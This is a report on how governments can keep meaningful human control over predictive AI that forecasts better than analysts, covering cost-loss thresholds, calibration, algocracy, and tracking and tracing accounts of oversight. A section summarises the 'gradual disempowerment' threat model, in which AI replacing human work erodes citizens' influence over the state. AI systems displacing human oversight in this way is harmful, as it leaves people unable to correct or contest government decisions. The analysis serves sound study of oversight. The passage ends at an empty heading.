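# Human control of government predictive AI that outperforms human analysts

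## Prediction, decision and control in government

Predictive AI is any system that outputs a probability, score or forecast about something not yet known. It may be a statistical formula with a dozen inputs or a large language model like those behind chatbots. Governments use such systems to estimate who will reoffend, where a storm will land and how many school places a town will need. In *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, Margetts (2022) counts prediction among the three main tasks AI performs for the state, alongside detecting unwanted behaviour and simulating policies.

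An official who doubts a prediction can usually ask an analyst for a second one. This helps less when an AI predicts better than the analyst, so human control has to rest on something other than checking its predictions.

### What governments predict

A risk score is a prediction about one person or case. The prison and probation service in England and Wales scores people for their chance of reoffending, and the scores are used in pre-sentence reports for the courts, in sentence plans and in allocating cases to staff. A score is never the sole ground for a decision, according to *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, a Ministry of Justice study by Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025). The service profiles more than 1,300 people a day, according to the campaign group Statewatch in *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*.

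Physical forecasts cover things such as weather and rivers. Costa (2026) reported in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin* that Dublin City Council is piloting an AI system that could warn of major floods 13 to 21 hours ahead. The council expects this to give its response teams more time to prepare.

An event forecast is a probability for a public event such as an election result or an invasion. In the British government, such forecasts would fit most naturally into work like that of the Cabinet Office's foresight team, which carries out an annual scan of the year ahead. Its head, James Ancell, described the team's methods in *How AI will reshape government analysis*, an undated Government Analysis Function post for civil service analysts. A horizon scan need not contain numbers, and experts often prefer to leave them out, but nobody can hold a forecaster to a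 vague phrase. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, told a conference in June 2026 that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

Evidence about a forecaster's skill builds up at very different speeds in these fields. Hurricane forecasters learn how far off they were within days, many times a season. Setchi and colleagues had to follow people for nine years to see who went on to commit serious violence. Invasions are rare and differ greatly from one another, so they provide few comparable cases for judging a forecaster.

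### What makes a probability good

Margetts raises the difficulty of saying what a risk score of 65% means for an individual child who may suffer abuse. Taken alone, the score means very little. Its meaning comes from the group of children who share it. If the forecaster is good, about 65 of every hundred children with that score will come to harm. Forecasters call this property calibration. Events with a forecast of 70% should happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

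Calibration is necessary, but calibrated forecasts can easily be useless. Suppose a river floods on three of ten stormy days. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance every day and is perfectly calibrated. Forecaster B gives 60% on five of the days, which include all three floods, and 0% on the other five. B is also perfectly calibrated, and its forecasts are more helpful.

The Brier score captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0, and lower is better:

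- A: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21
- B: (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12

Someone who answered 50% every day would score 0.25. B does better than A by distinguishing dangerous days from safe ones. Tetlock calls this resolution and ranks it beside calibration as the mark of a good forecaster.

Even a useful forecaster can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In research by Setchi and colleagues, 4.5% of the men in the study went on to commit serious violence, compared with roughly one in five of those flagged by the best model. The flagged men were therefore about four times as likely as the whole group to commit serious violence, but about four in five of them did not.

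### From a probability to an action

Whether 8% is a high or a low chance depends on what an official could do about it, and at what price. Meteorologists have a standard way of working this out. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, imagine someone who will suffer a loss L if bad weather strikes and who can avoid it by spending C beforehand. If the probability of the bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs C whatever happens. It therefore pays to act when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

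p > C/L.

Suppose that evacuating a town below a swollen river costs 2 million and avoids a loss of 20 million if the river floods. The town should then evacuate if the probability of a flood is above 2/20, or 10%. The town's analyst estimates 15%, so the expected loss from staying is 3 million and the town should evacuate. The AI's forecast is 8%, which lowers the expected loss to 1.6 million, so people should stay at home.

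The change of forecaster reversed the decision even though C and L stayed the same. Officials had chosen both, including the figure for death and injury (Palmer and Richardson acknowledge that the loss includes human suffering and that the method needs a number for it). On the usual division of labour, in which experts supply facts and officials supply values, the decision still counts as theirs.

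Officials who still want to evacuate can dispute the 8% forecast. Or they can revise their estimates of the stakes until 8% justifies evacuating, by putting the loss above 25 million or the cost of evacuating below 1.6 million. If they do this after seeing the forecast, they are overriding it while appearing to follow it.

The officials can also work out how confident they need to be in the AI's number. Suppose one of the two numbers is right, but they do not know which. Evacuating wastes 0.4 million on average if the true chance is 8%, while staying wastes 1 million on average if it is 15%. They should therefore evacuate unless they are more than about 71% confident in the AI's number. They still have to judge how far to trust the AI, and its record on comparable floods would be the best guide.

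Officials can learn little from whether a flood occurs on the day. If they evacuate when the true chance of a flood is 15%, there will be no flood 17 times in 20, and the evacuation will usually look like a mistake even though the forecast was accurate.

A good average score does not quite settle whether to trust a forecaster either. Palmer and Richardson explain, following a 1966 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, that a standard skill measure built on the Brier score equals a forecast's economic value averaged over every cost-loss ratio from 0 to 1. The town has only one ratio, near 10%, so a forecaster with the better overall score could still be the worse guide for its decision.

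### How formulas overtook experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' informal judgement with fixed rules for combining the facts of a case. The few studies then available favoured the rules. Meehl stated this conclusion more bluntly in a later summary of subsequent research, reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies from many fields and found that the expert's informal judgement was more accurate in no more than 5% of them. The rules were not necessarily more accurate in all the others, since some may have been ties.

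Setchi and colleagues cite research from over 30 countries suggesting that structured tools also predict violent reoffending better than clinical judgement alone. Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. *A systematic review of studies comparing diagnostic clinical prediction rules* covered 46 comparisons between rules and doctors. The rules missed fewer cases of disease than doctors in only two, and in both they raised more false alarms. An agency considering a formula should therefore want evidence from its own field.

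Experts could follow many of the formulas that beat them. The English and Welsh probation tools still restrict their criminal-history inputs to counts that a person can do by mental arithmetic. Setchi and colleagues tested more elaborate summaries, which weighted offences by how recent and severe they were. These predicted serious violence better than simple counts, but a probation officer could not work them out unaided.

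### Three ways AI can exceed an analyst

The most obvious way AI can outperform human analysts is in accuracy. By early September 2026 Google DeepMind's hurricane model was predicting storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast of the US National Hurricane Center, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The centre's forecasters had already begun to consult AI models for that forecast, so the model was outperforming people who could use AI themselves. This was a rapid change. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), which looks back on the 2025 season, Hogsett was still urging the public to rely on the official forecast because he considered it more skilful than any single model. Tetlock said in June that AI may soon be very close to the best humans at predicting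 public events, or better than them.

AI can also outperform analysts on scale and speed even when it is no more accurate on a single case. A conventional weather model solves the equations of the atmosphere for each forecast on an enormous supercomputer. An AI model applies relationships learned from decades of past weather and runs far faster. Hogsett expects that forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes to look at for one storm. No team of analysts could produce that many by hand or review each one.

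A predictive system can also be opaque, meaning that the people relying on it cannot understand the reasons for its output. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, found that DeepMind's model had beaten all the other computer models over the 2025 season but still urged caution, according to a report carried by KION. He said AI models are "kind of a black box" to forecasters, looking for patterns in past data with no tie to physics. Hogsett concedes that researchers are still working on how to show forecasters why a model gave its answer.

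Opacity is sometimes avoidable. In a probation study, Setchi and colleagues compared three kinds of model on a measure of how well each picks out a rare outcome, where random guessing would score 0.045 for men. A traditional formula scored 0.137, and a complex model that is hard to inspect scored 0.140. The researchers recommended a third design, which scored 0.139 and whose predictions people can split into separate, additive parts. It performed almost as well as the complex model, but this result gives no reason to assume that the gap would be as small for predicting hurricanes or wars.

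### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually describe human control by where a person stands in relation to the "loop" that runs from data to action. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms* gives the common definitions:

- With a human in the loop, a person reviews the inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. In the flood example, an official reads the forecast and orders the evacuation.
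- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Alerts would go out to residents automatically unless the duty officer cancelled them.
- With a human out of the loop, the system decides and acts with no human involved, as when a flood gate closes on its own.

Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), adds a human in command, who decides what the system may do, sets its limits, audits the results and can suspend it, but does not review individual outputs. In this report, human oversight means that a person reviews outputs and has the power to change or stop them. A human in command is instead part of institutional oversight, the bodies and procedures that govern whether and how an agency uses the system.

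None of these labels shows that anyone is in control. The town's official was in the loop and made the final decision, yet a change of forecaster still reversed the action. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) object to policymakers "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and want them to regulate the whole system of person and machine. The Spanish portal adds that pressure to reduce the human role grows as a system improves. If the system is right 99% of the time, paying someone to watch it can seem unnecessary. One reason to keep oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which makes errors in the remaining 1% hard to catch, though the same bias is a reason to doubt that the overseer will catch many of them.

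### The case for better prediction

Laura Gilbert, who has worked inside the British government, argues for using such systems in government by pointing to how policy is made without them. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), she recalls watching four men produce a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning.

Gilbert's main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. It split the probation service in two and gave lower-risk cases to 21 private companies, which the government would pay by results. Reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company, so the ministry had agreed to pay for outcomes it could not properly measure. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of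 offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

In a second, minor example, the ministry told prison staff in April 2022 to stop calling prisoners "residents", arguing that soft language had damaged public confidence in the justice system. Gilbert could find no polling on this, and suspects that nobody behind the directive had read the decades of research on how labels affect people leaving prison.

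This is persuasive evidence that policymakers predict badly, but weaker evidence that they lack good predictors. Gilbert reports that probation staff objected to the 2014 reform, and that in 2016 a parliamentary committee warned that the payment model could not work. People had forecast the failure, but the ministry went ahead. An accurate AI would have helped only if ministers had been more willing to listen to it than to their own staff.

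Ministers also needed a difficult kind of prediction, a causal forecast of what difference the reform would make compared with leaving probation alone. Being able to predict which offenders will return to prison is not enough to make such a forecast. Gilbert admits to finding no clean causal study on the "residents" directive, so an AI would have had little direct evidence to work from either.

### Judgement before deployment

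Ancell's post for the Government Analysis Function describes three possible futures for government analysts over the next five years. In "Human Guardrails", analysts verify everything the AI produces before it reaches a decision-maker. In "Self-Service", ministers query the AI systems directly. In "Prediction Engines", AI forecasts how policies will turn out, and analysts help ministers interpret the forecasts and notice human factors the AI may have missed.

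Ancell expects a blend of the three, but "Human Guardrails" and "Prediction Engines" do not combine easily. Analysts can verify a figure by tracing it to its source or recalculating it, but neither method works for a forecast of a future event that they could not have made themselves and that relies on patterns they cannot follow. Ancell also lists the risk of "skill fade" from handing over too much thinking for too long, which would leave the people who interpret the AI's output a little less able to do so each year.

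Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, spoke at the same June 2026 conference as Tetlock. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's account, she welcomed prediction up to the point of decision but demanded "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility before deployment decisions are made". This is close to what scholars call meaningful human control, which requires that outcomes respond to human reasons and can be traced to people who are able to understand and answer for them.

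Kayyem, like the cost-loss rule, separates the probability from the action. In the town by the river, an official would sign the order to evacuate or the decision to stay. The official would know what an evacuation costs and what a flood would destroy, and would see the 8% probability. Whether signing amounts to judgement depends on what the official, or anyone the official can ask, can know about that probability.

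## Arguments about legitimacy and the conditions of control

When the official by the river signs the decision to stay, a whole town has to live with an 8% forecast that nobody in the council offices could have made. Residents could complain that the council has no right to govern them by a number it cannot explain. This is a complaint about legitimacy, an old subject in political philosophy. They could also complain that the official did not really decide anything. That complaint concerns control, and much of the writing on control grew out of a dispute over autonomous weapons.

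### Rule by experts and rule by algorithm

A public body is legitimate if it may rightfully coerce people. Instrumentalists think it earns that right through results, such as less crime or fewer drownings. Proceduralists think the right depends on how officials make decisions, especially whether the people affected can understand the process and have a say in it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) combines the two views, because caring only about results could justify abusing a witness to get accurate evidence, and caring only about procedure could justify a respectful process that reliably ends in disaster.

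The political philosopher David Estlund showed where an attachment to results can lead. In Danaher's reconstruction the argument runs:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, against which people ought to judge the legitimacy of public decisions.
2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of those outcomes than the rest.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold sole or predominant authority.
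4. Public decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if a knowledgeable elite makes them.

Estlund calls such a system an epistocracy and rejects it. He holds that people must be able to accept a procedure for reasons they can understand. An elite may be unable to give such reasons, either because its members know more than they can put into words or because they can explain themselves only to one another.

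Estlund had in mind a fixed class of people who know better on all kinds of decisions. Danaher, following an earlier critic of Estlund, drops that assumption and allows that a group's advantage might cover only a few kinds of decision and last only a short time. This makes the argument far easier to apply to software, since a hurricane model only has to predict hurricanes better than people do. On this argument, if good outcomes make decisions legitimate and an algorithm achieves them more reliably than people do, authority should shift to the algorithm.

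Danaher calls the result an algocracy. He does not mean that computers seize power. He means a system of government in which algorithms gather and process the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people inside it can do. There may still be an official signing every order. His case against it is short:

1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
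2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. That reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher distinguishes this worry, opacity, from the more familiar one about privacy. He calls the privacy worry hiddenness, meaning that organisations collect and use people's data covertly and without consent. Even if a council hid nothing and published its flood model's code and training data in full, residents would be no closer to understanding the 8%.

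His example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to shelve goods by type, so anyone could find a book by looking among the books. Amazon's "chaotic storage" algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less space and moves stock faster. Workers know what the system is for and why it is efficient, but they cannot find anything without it.

Danaher thinks citizens need more than a general understanding of an algorithm, though they need not follow every line of its code. If taxpayers know only that an algorithm picks out likely evaders, they cannot dispute the factors it uses. He thinks a state that coerces its citizens owes them, as moral equals, the chance to do so.

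He also doubts that governments can just choose systems people understand. Companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, and agencies fear that people will game published ones. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, so their programmers often cannot say why a particular output appeared. New algorithms are also built on older ones by other teams, so understanding one of them may explain little. These obstacles vary considerably from case to case. Setchi and colleagues found that the probation service could choose an inspectable model with almost no loss of accuracy.

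### Resistance and accommodation

The writer Evgeny Morozov urges citizens to resist algorithmic government, if necessary by sabotaging it. Danaher thinks this would be hard, because people depend every day on the devices that supply the data. More importantly, he thinks resistance could be wrong. An algorithm can find patterns of tax evasion that short-staffed agencies would miss. Danaher also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from the implicit bias of human officials. Programmers can build their own biases into a system, but they can also look for them and filter them out.

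The alternative is to keep using the algorithms and find a way for people to stay involved. Danaher considers four ways and is unhappy with all of them.

The most familiar remedy is human review, which European data protection law already required for some automated decisions when he wrote. Review is impossible if nobody can interpret the process. If only specialists can interpret it, everyone else, including the courts, has to trust them, which is again a form of epistocracy, or rule by those with superior knowledge.

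Danaher next considers drugs or implants that improve human thinking. Modest improvements would bring more people up to the level of the cleverest humans, which does not help with a system that the cleverest humans cannot follow. He is equally doubtful about "sousveillance", in which citizens turn recording devices on the authorities, because it would give citizens more data without helping them understand it.

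The last idea is to give each citizen an AI assistant to interpret the government's AI. Danaher objects by analogy with chess, where teams of humans and computers were playing the best games at the time. The strongest human players were not always the best partners because they second-guessed the machine too often. An experienced flood engineer might do the same. If working well with a machine mostly means deferring to it, the assistant will not make the citizen a participant.

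Danaher's best hope is that the law restricts government to systems that human experts can understand, and that enhancement spreads this expertise widely enough to prevent an elite from forming. He is pessimistic about this combination, and the enhancement remains speculative. The legal restriction needs no new technology, but it would make predictions less accurate wherever an opaque system predicts much better, which in hurricane forecasting could lead to more deaths.

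### Does accuracy confer authority?

Estlund's argument relies on a loose use of the word "outcomes". For superior knowledge to justify authority, the elite has to know which outcomes are worth having. An accurate flood model supplies the probability in the cost-loss rule, not that knowledge. Its accuracy is a good reason to defer to it about the probability, but not about the price of an evacuation or the value of a life.

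This reply would be weak if knowing the facts always settled what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, collects arguments that it often does not. One is the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not equal in value either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the matter, and it need not. Similarly, suppose that an AI perfectly predicts the results of two flood defence plans, one of which saves a medieval town centre and the other the farms upstream. Even if the council fully believed the forecast, it might not settle which plan to choose.

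Kozlovski also describes Ruth Chang's view that when reasons run out in such choices, a person can commit to one option and thereby create a reason for it. If that is right, a council can make a commitment that no forecaster could make on its behalf.

An instrumentalist might answer that an AI could predict values too, perhaps by forecasting which plan the residents will be glad of in ten years. Such a forecast would be useful, but it is not the same as the residents' approval, just as predicting every election correctly would not give a pollster the right to appoint the government.

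So predicting facts accurately does not give a system the authority to choose goals. But officials can keep that authority and still have nothing left to decide, because once the town has fixed its costs and losses, whoever supplies the probability determines what it does. Somebody also has to choose what the system should predict. If it forecasts flooding in houses but not in fields, farmers are already at a disadvantage when officials see the forecast.

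Danaher's argument still holds given this distinction, because it is about comprehension as well as authority. Its weak point is how much comprehension it requires. Few people who obey a storm warning today could follow the physics behind it, so a lot of ordinary government would fail a strict version of his requirement. Danaher accepts that deference to experts is part of the status quo, but he calls it a compromise that people should overcome if they can.

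The requirement is more convincing for risk scores than for storm forecasts, because a risk score judges a person, who can be wronged if the grounds are improper. A prisoner may know that a record is wrong, or may suspect that a score reflects something the law forbids officials to consider, such as ethnicity. Using a forbidden reason is wrong even if the score is accurate, so the prisoner needs to know the reasons for the score.

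### A state that no longer needs its people

Danaher fears that a government could lose its right to rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments could stop having reasons to care what people want, even if no AI is hostile or seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why states and economies serve people at all, however imperfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems cannot run without them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this second kind of influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

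If AI replaced most human work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits instead of its citizens' labour. It would then have little incentive to ensure that citizens were represented. Each step towards this could be sensible, because an organisation that insists on strict human oversight will be slower than one that does not, and may lose out to it. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the takeover more likely. For example, a ministry that expects AI to do its forecasting has little reason to train junior analysts, and may have no senior analysts in ten years.

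Kulveit and colleagues expect the problem to be hard to correct because it spreads. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers with AI can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that humans are selfish and closed-minded, and that an AI aligned with their interests might handle hard problems much better. If such an AI also increased people's effective control over their situation, as the reply suggests it could, refusing to hand decisions over would be a grave mistake. The reply also asks why societies could not deal with the problems as they emerge. *Why do we need social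 singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism behind such scenarios and observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

The point about aligned AI is a good answer to the worry that AI will govern badly, but a weaker answer to the worry about bargaining power. If a state governs its citizens well but does not need them, they depend on it to stay benevolent and have fewer ways to object if it changes.

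However, governments can override staff they depend on. Ministers did so in 2014 with probation staff, without whom the service could not function. Forecasters are also a tiny part of any workforce, so a state that replaced all of them would depend on its citizens almost as much as before. Better prediction alone is therefore unlikely to bring about the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it could still lead governments to replace the people best able to tell a minister that a forecast is wrong.

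### From human control to meaningful human control

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence had been less firm. It described moving from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to one that fires on them by itself as "only a small technical step" that could be entirely legal.

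*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal controls on weapons, responded to this gap. It pointed out that some human always sets the parameters of a mission. A promise of "human control" therefore rules out very little. The paper called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information, including why the system has suggested a particular target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. In a briefing for MPs, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

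The ministry had described the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to military advantage, as a difficult problem for a machine to solve. Article 36 objected that it is not the kind of problem that has a solution. Commanders must weigh the harm against the advantage, and no formula gives the point at which harm becomes excessive. An excellent forecast of casualties would help, but the commander would still have to make that judgement.

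As the phrase spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks". In *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, UNIDIR warned that people who use the phrase should say what the human is supposed to control. This applies to forecasts too, since an official might control each prediction, each decision based on one, or only the rules for using the system. The official by the river meets part of Article 36's standard by taking a positive action and being accountable for it, but lacks the information it requires, since nobody can say why the forecast is 8% and not 15%.

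### Tracking

Article 36 gave requirements without a theory behind them, which *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplies. It adapts the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A severe phobia of going outdoors can make that process unresponsive, so that someone sees an excellent reason to help a stranger in the street and still cannot go. The paper treats a machine and the people around it as one such process, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

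The condition about responsiveness, called tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Besides giving the right result today, the system would have to give a different result if the reasons or the facts were different, much as a thermometer would read higher in a warmer room.

Their example of a failure is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake. Researchers then found that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

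The town's decision responds well to moral reasons. If the official learned that moving hospital patients would probably kill several of them, the official would have a stronger reason not to evacuate and could change the decision. The decision would still track human reasons if the council had set the threshold in advance and the alert went out automatically, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count the reasons of legislators and designers.

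The part of the condition that concerns facts is harder to meet. Suppose a dam upstream is about to fail. The forecast should rise, but it will not if the model receives no data about the dam, and the official cannot tell from the 8% whether the model has that data. Engineers could find out beforehand by feeding the model altered inputs and comparing its past forecasts with what the river did. An institution can therefore meet this part of the condition even though the official on duty cannot.

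If a town's officials want to save lives from floods and the AI responds to the state of the river more reliably than their analyst, using it makes the town's actions follow the officials' reasons more closely. If they insisted on the analyst's weaker forecast because they could understand it, they would have less control over whether people drown.

### Tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other condition, tracing, is harder to meet when a system forecasts better than human analysts. It requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

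The two kinds of understanding can easily belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone has behaved reasonably. A government that buys a forecasting system from a company could create the same split without noticing.

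Kozlovski asks whether the condition requires someone to understand a system's inner logic or only how it typically behaves, and notes that the theory deliberately leaves this open. The answer determines whether an official with a superior forecast can meet the condition. The official can learn how the model typically behaves from its record and the conditions in which it fails, but perhaps nobody can know why it produced 8% tonight.

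Kozlovski discusses a case in which a manager, Herbert, rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited but opaque system that turns out to be biased against Black women. Herbert could not have known about the bias, so it seems unfair to blame him, and his only explanation for the rejection is that the system recommended it. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert has become a messenger for the system's verdict.

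The flood official is in a better position than Herbert. If the river floods, the official can tell residents that the town evacuates above 10%, that the forecast was 8%, and that comparable forecasts have been well calibrated. This justifies the decision not to evacuate, even though it doesn't explain why the forecast was low. The same kind of justification would be a poor one for refusing someone parole, because an accurate score can still be based on a reason the law forbids.

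Tracing also allows responsibility to rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to pilots, who have to defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Pilots must check beforehand, personally or through others, that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. If they do so properly and an engineer has been careless, responsibility traces back to the engineer.

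On this account, an official who cannot check tonight's forecast may still be responsible for it because of what they did or failed to do when the council adopted the system. This standard is demanding, since most duty officers have no part in that decision, and responsibility falls instead on the person who approved the purchase.

### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. Three of them are largely a matter of preparation, and an institution is better placed to supply them than any single official:

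- **A moral operating domain.** Designers should set out where the system can work and where it ought to. A council could exclude rivers with too little data because the model will be unreliable there, and exclude the use of flood scores to refuse people housing because it finds that wrong.
- **Compatible representations.** People and machine need to have the same thing in mind. If the model counts water over the bank as a flood and the official is thinking of water in kitchens, they will misread each other's 8%.
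- **Links from actions to people.** Whoever makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should be able to work back from any outcome to the human decisions behind it. Good records make the second part possible.

The remaining property is harder to satisfy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The official by the river has full authority to reject the forecast but is less able than the AI to judge it. Under a strict reading of the rule, the council should either improve the official's ability or reduce the official's authority over the forecast. The official and the council could keep their authority to judge the stakes, because their ability to do so is not in doubt. Many people would see a ban on rejecting the forecast as a loss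 of human control, but the ban appears to follow from a theory of human control.

That conclusion does not follow if the official sometimes has information that the model lacks, such as the state of the dam. Which of them is more accurate can then change from one night to the next, and a rule of always following the model would override the official even on nights when the official is right.

### When overruling the forecast makes sense

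Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an individual overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The overseer must be able to make a difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with what counts as enough depending on the setting.

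An official keeps causal power even when an AI forecasts better than they do, because they can still order the buses. That option would become what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option if, for example, the official's superiors routinely reversed every decision that departed from the forecast. An institution can grant or remove causal power regardless of how accurate the AI is.

Overseers can also keep their self-control in principle, but long stretches of uneventful work wear it down. Sterz and colleagues mention people who oversee fleets of autonomous vehicles and cannot keep their minds from wandering. An official who makes a flood decision twice a year should stay attentive, but one who approves two hundred risk scores a day probably will not. A more accurate system makes this worse because it gives the overseer less reason to look. An employer can shorten shifts and vary the work,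 but the official still has to stay attentive.

Fitting intentions do not depend on who forecasts better either, but incentives, including those created by accountability, can distort them. Overseers who have to write a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it when they cannot explain their doubts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work more motivating and satisfying could encourage better intentions, though designers may be unable to stop people who mean harm.

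Epistemic access is the condition most likely to go unmet. Sterz and colleagues require the official to know enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it, though not to have perfect knowledge. Here the risk is that the forecast is wrong, and the official is worse than the AI at judging whether it is. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that people oversee systems designed to overcome human imperfections.

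A small calculation shows how much is lost. Suppose that the AI correctly calls 90 of every 100 cases as "flood" or "no flood", that the official gets 80 right, and that their mistakes are independent. They will both be right in 72 cases and both wrong in 2. In the 26 cases where they disagree, the AI will be right in 18 and the official in 8.

The two disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of these, or 69%. An official who overruled it every time would lower the town's accuracy from 90% to 80%. Overruling helps only if the official reverses more of the AI's 8 errors than of its 18 correct predictions. The official might manage that after a telephone call about a failing dam, but probably not with just a strong feeling that the number looks low.

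The official's forecasts are less accurate than the AI's, but they are still useful because they help identify which of the AI's forecasts to check again. When the two agree, they are right in 72 of 74 cases (97%). When they disagree, the AI is right in only 69% of cases, compared with 90% overall. This check works only if the official makes a forecast before seeing the AI's, which is one of the arrangements Sterz and colleagues discuss for countering the influence of a machine's answer. It works less well if both rely on the same faulty river gauge, because they will then make the same mistakes.

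### What an institution can know

Other people in the council could have much of the knowledge that the official lacks. One person could study the model's record, another could test how it responds to unusual inputs, and a third could decide where it should not operate. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each of them meets the conditions. Their definition does not cover groups as such, although they think it could be adapted to do so. Tracing is stricter, because it requires one person who understands the system's capabilities and accepts responsibility for its effects. If a council's technical team understood the model and its chief executive accepted responsibility, the council would not meet this condition until the team had taught the chief executive enough about what the model can do.

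Accepting responsibility may in turn depend on having a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw drones. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker connection between themselves and a crash, than those who had one. If officials react the same way, naming one of them as responsible will not satisfy the tracing condition while the system leaves that official without a meaningful choice.

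Even a well-organised institution cannot check an individual forecast that is better than any its staff can produce. It can know how often similar forecasts have come true, but for an invasion there may be almost no similar forecasts. The foreign minister, and anyone the minister could consult, would then have little way of knowing whether a forecast of a 12% chance of invasion is right.

Even if an institution understands its system, Danaher's complaint remains unresolved for citizens, because only a small group of specialists would have that knowledge. If a flooded resident took the council to court, the judge would have to rely on those specialists, or others like them, to explain how good the forecasts were.

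## Forecasting tournaments between AI and the best human forecasters

A foreign minister who cannot check a 12% forecast of invasion can still ask how accurate the forecaster has been on other questions. For public events, most of the evidence comes from tournaments, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for things that have not happened yet and the organisers score them later. The human competitors are usually superforecasters, who have exceptional records in earlier tournaments, or professionals with similar credentials. They are probably harder to beat than most government analysts.

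By early December 2026, the best AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters on public questions that resolve within months. Nobody has shown that AI is clearly ahead, but it has caught up quickly, since professional forecasters were still winning comfortably in mid-2025.

### How ForecastBench works

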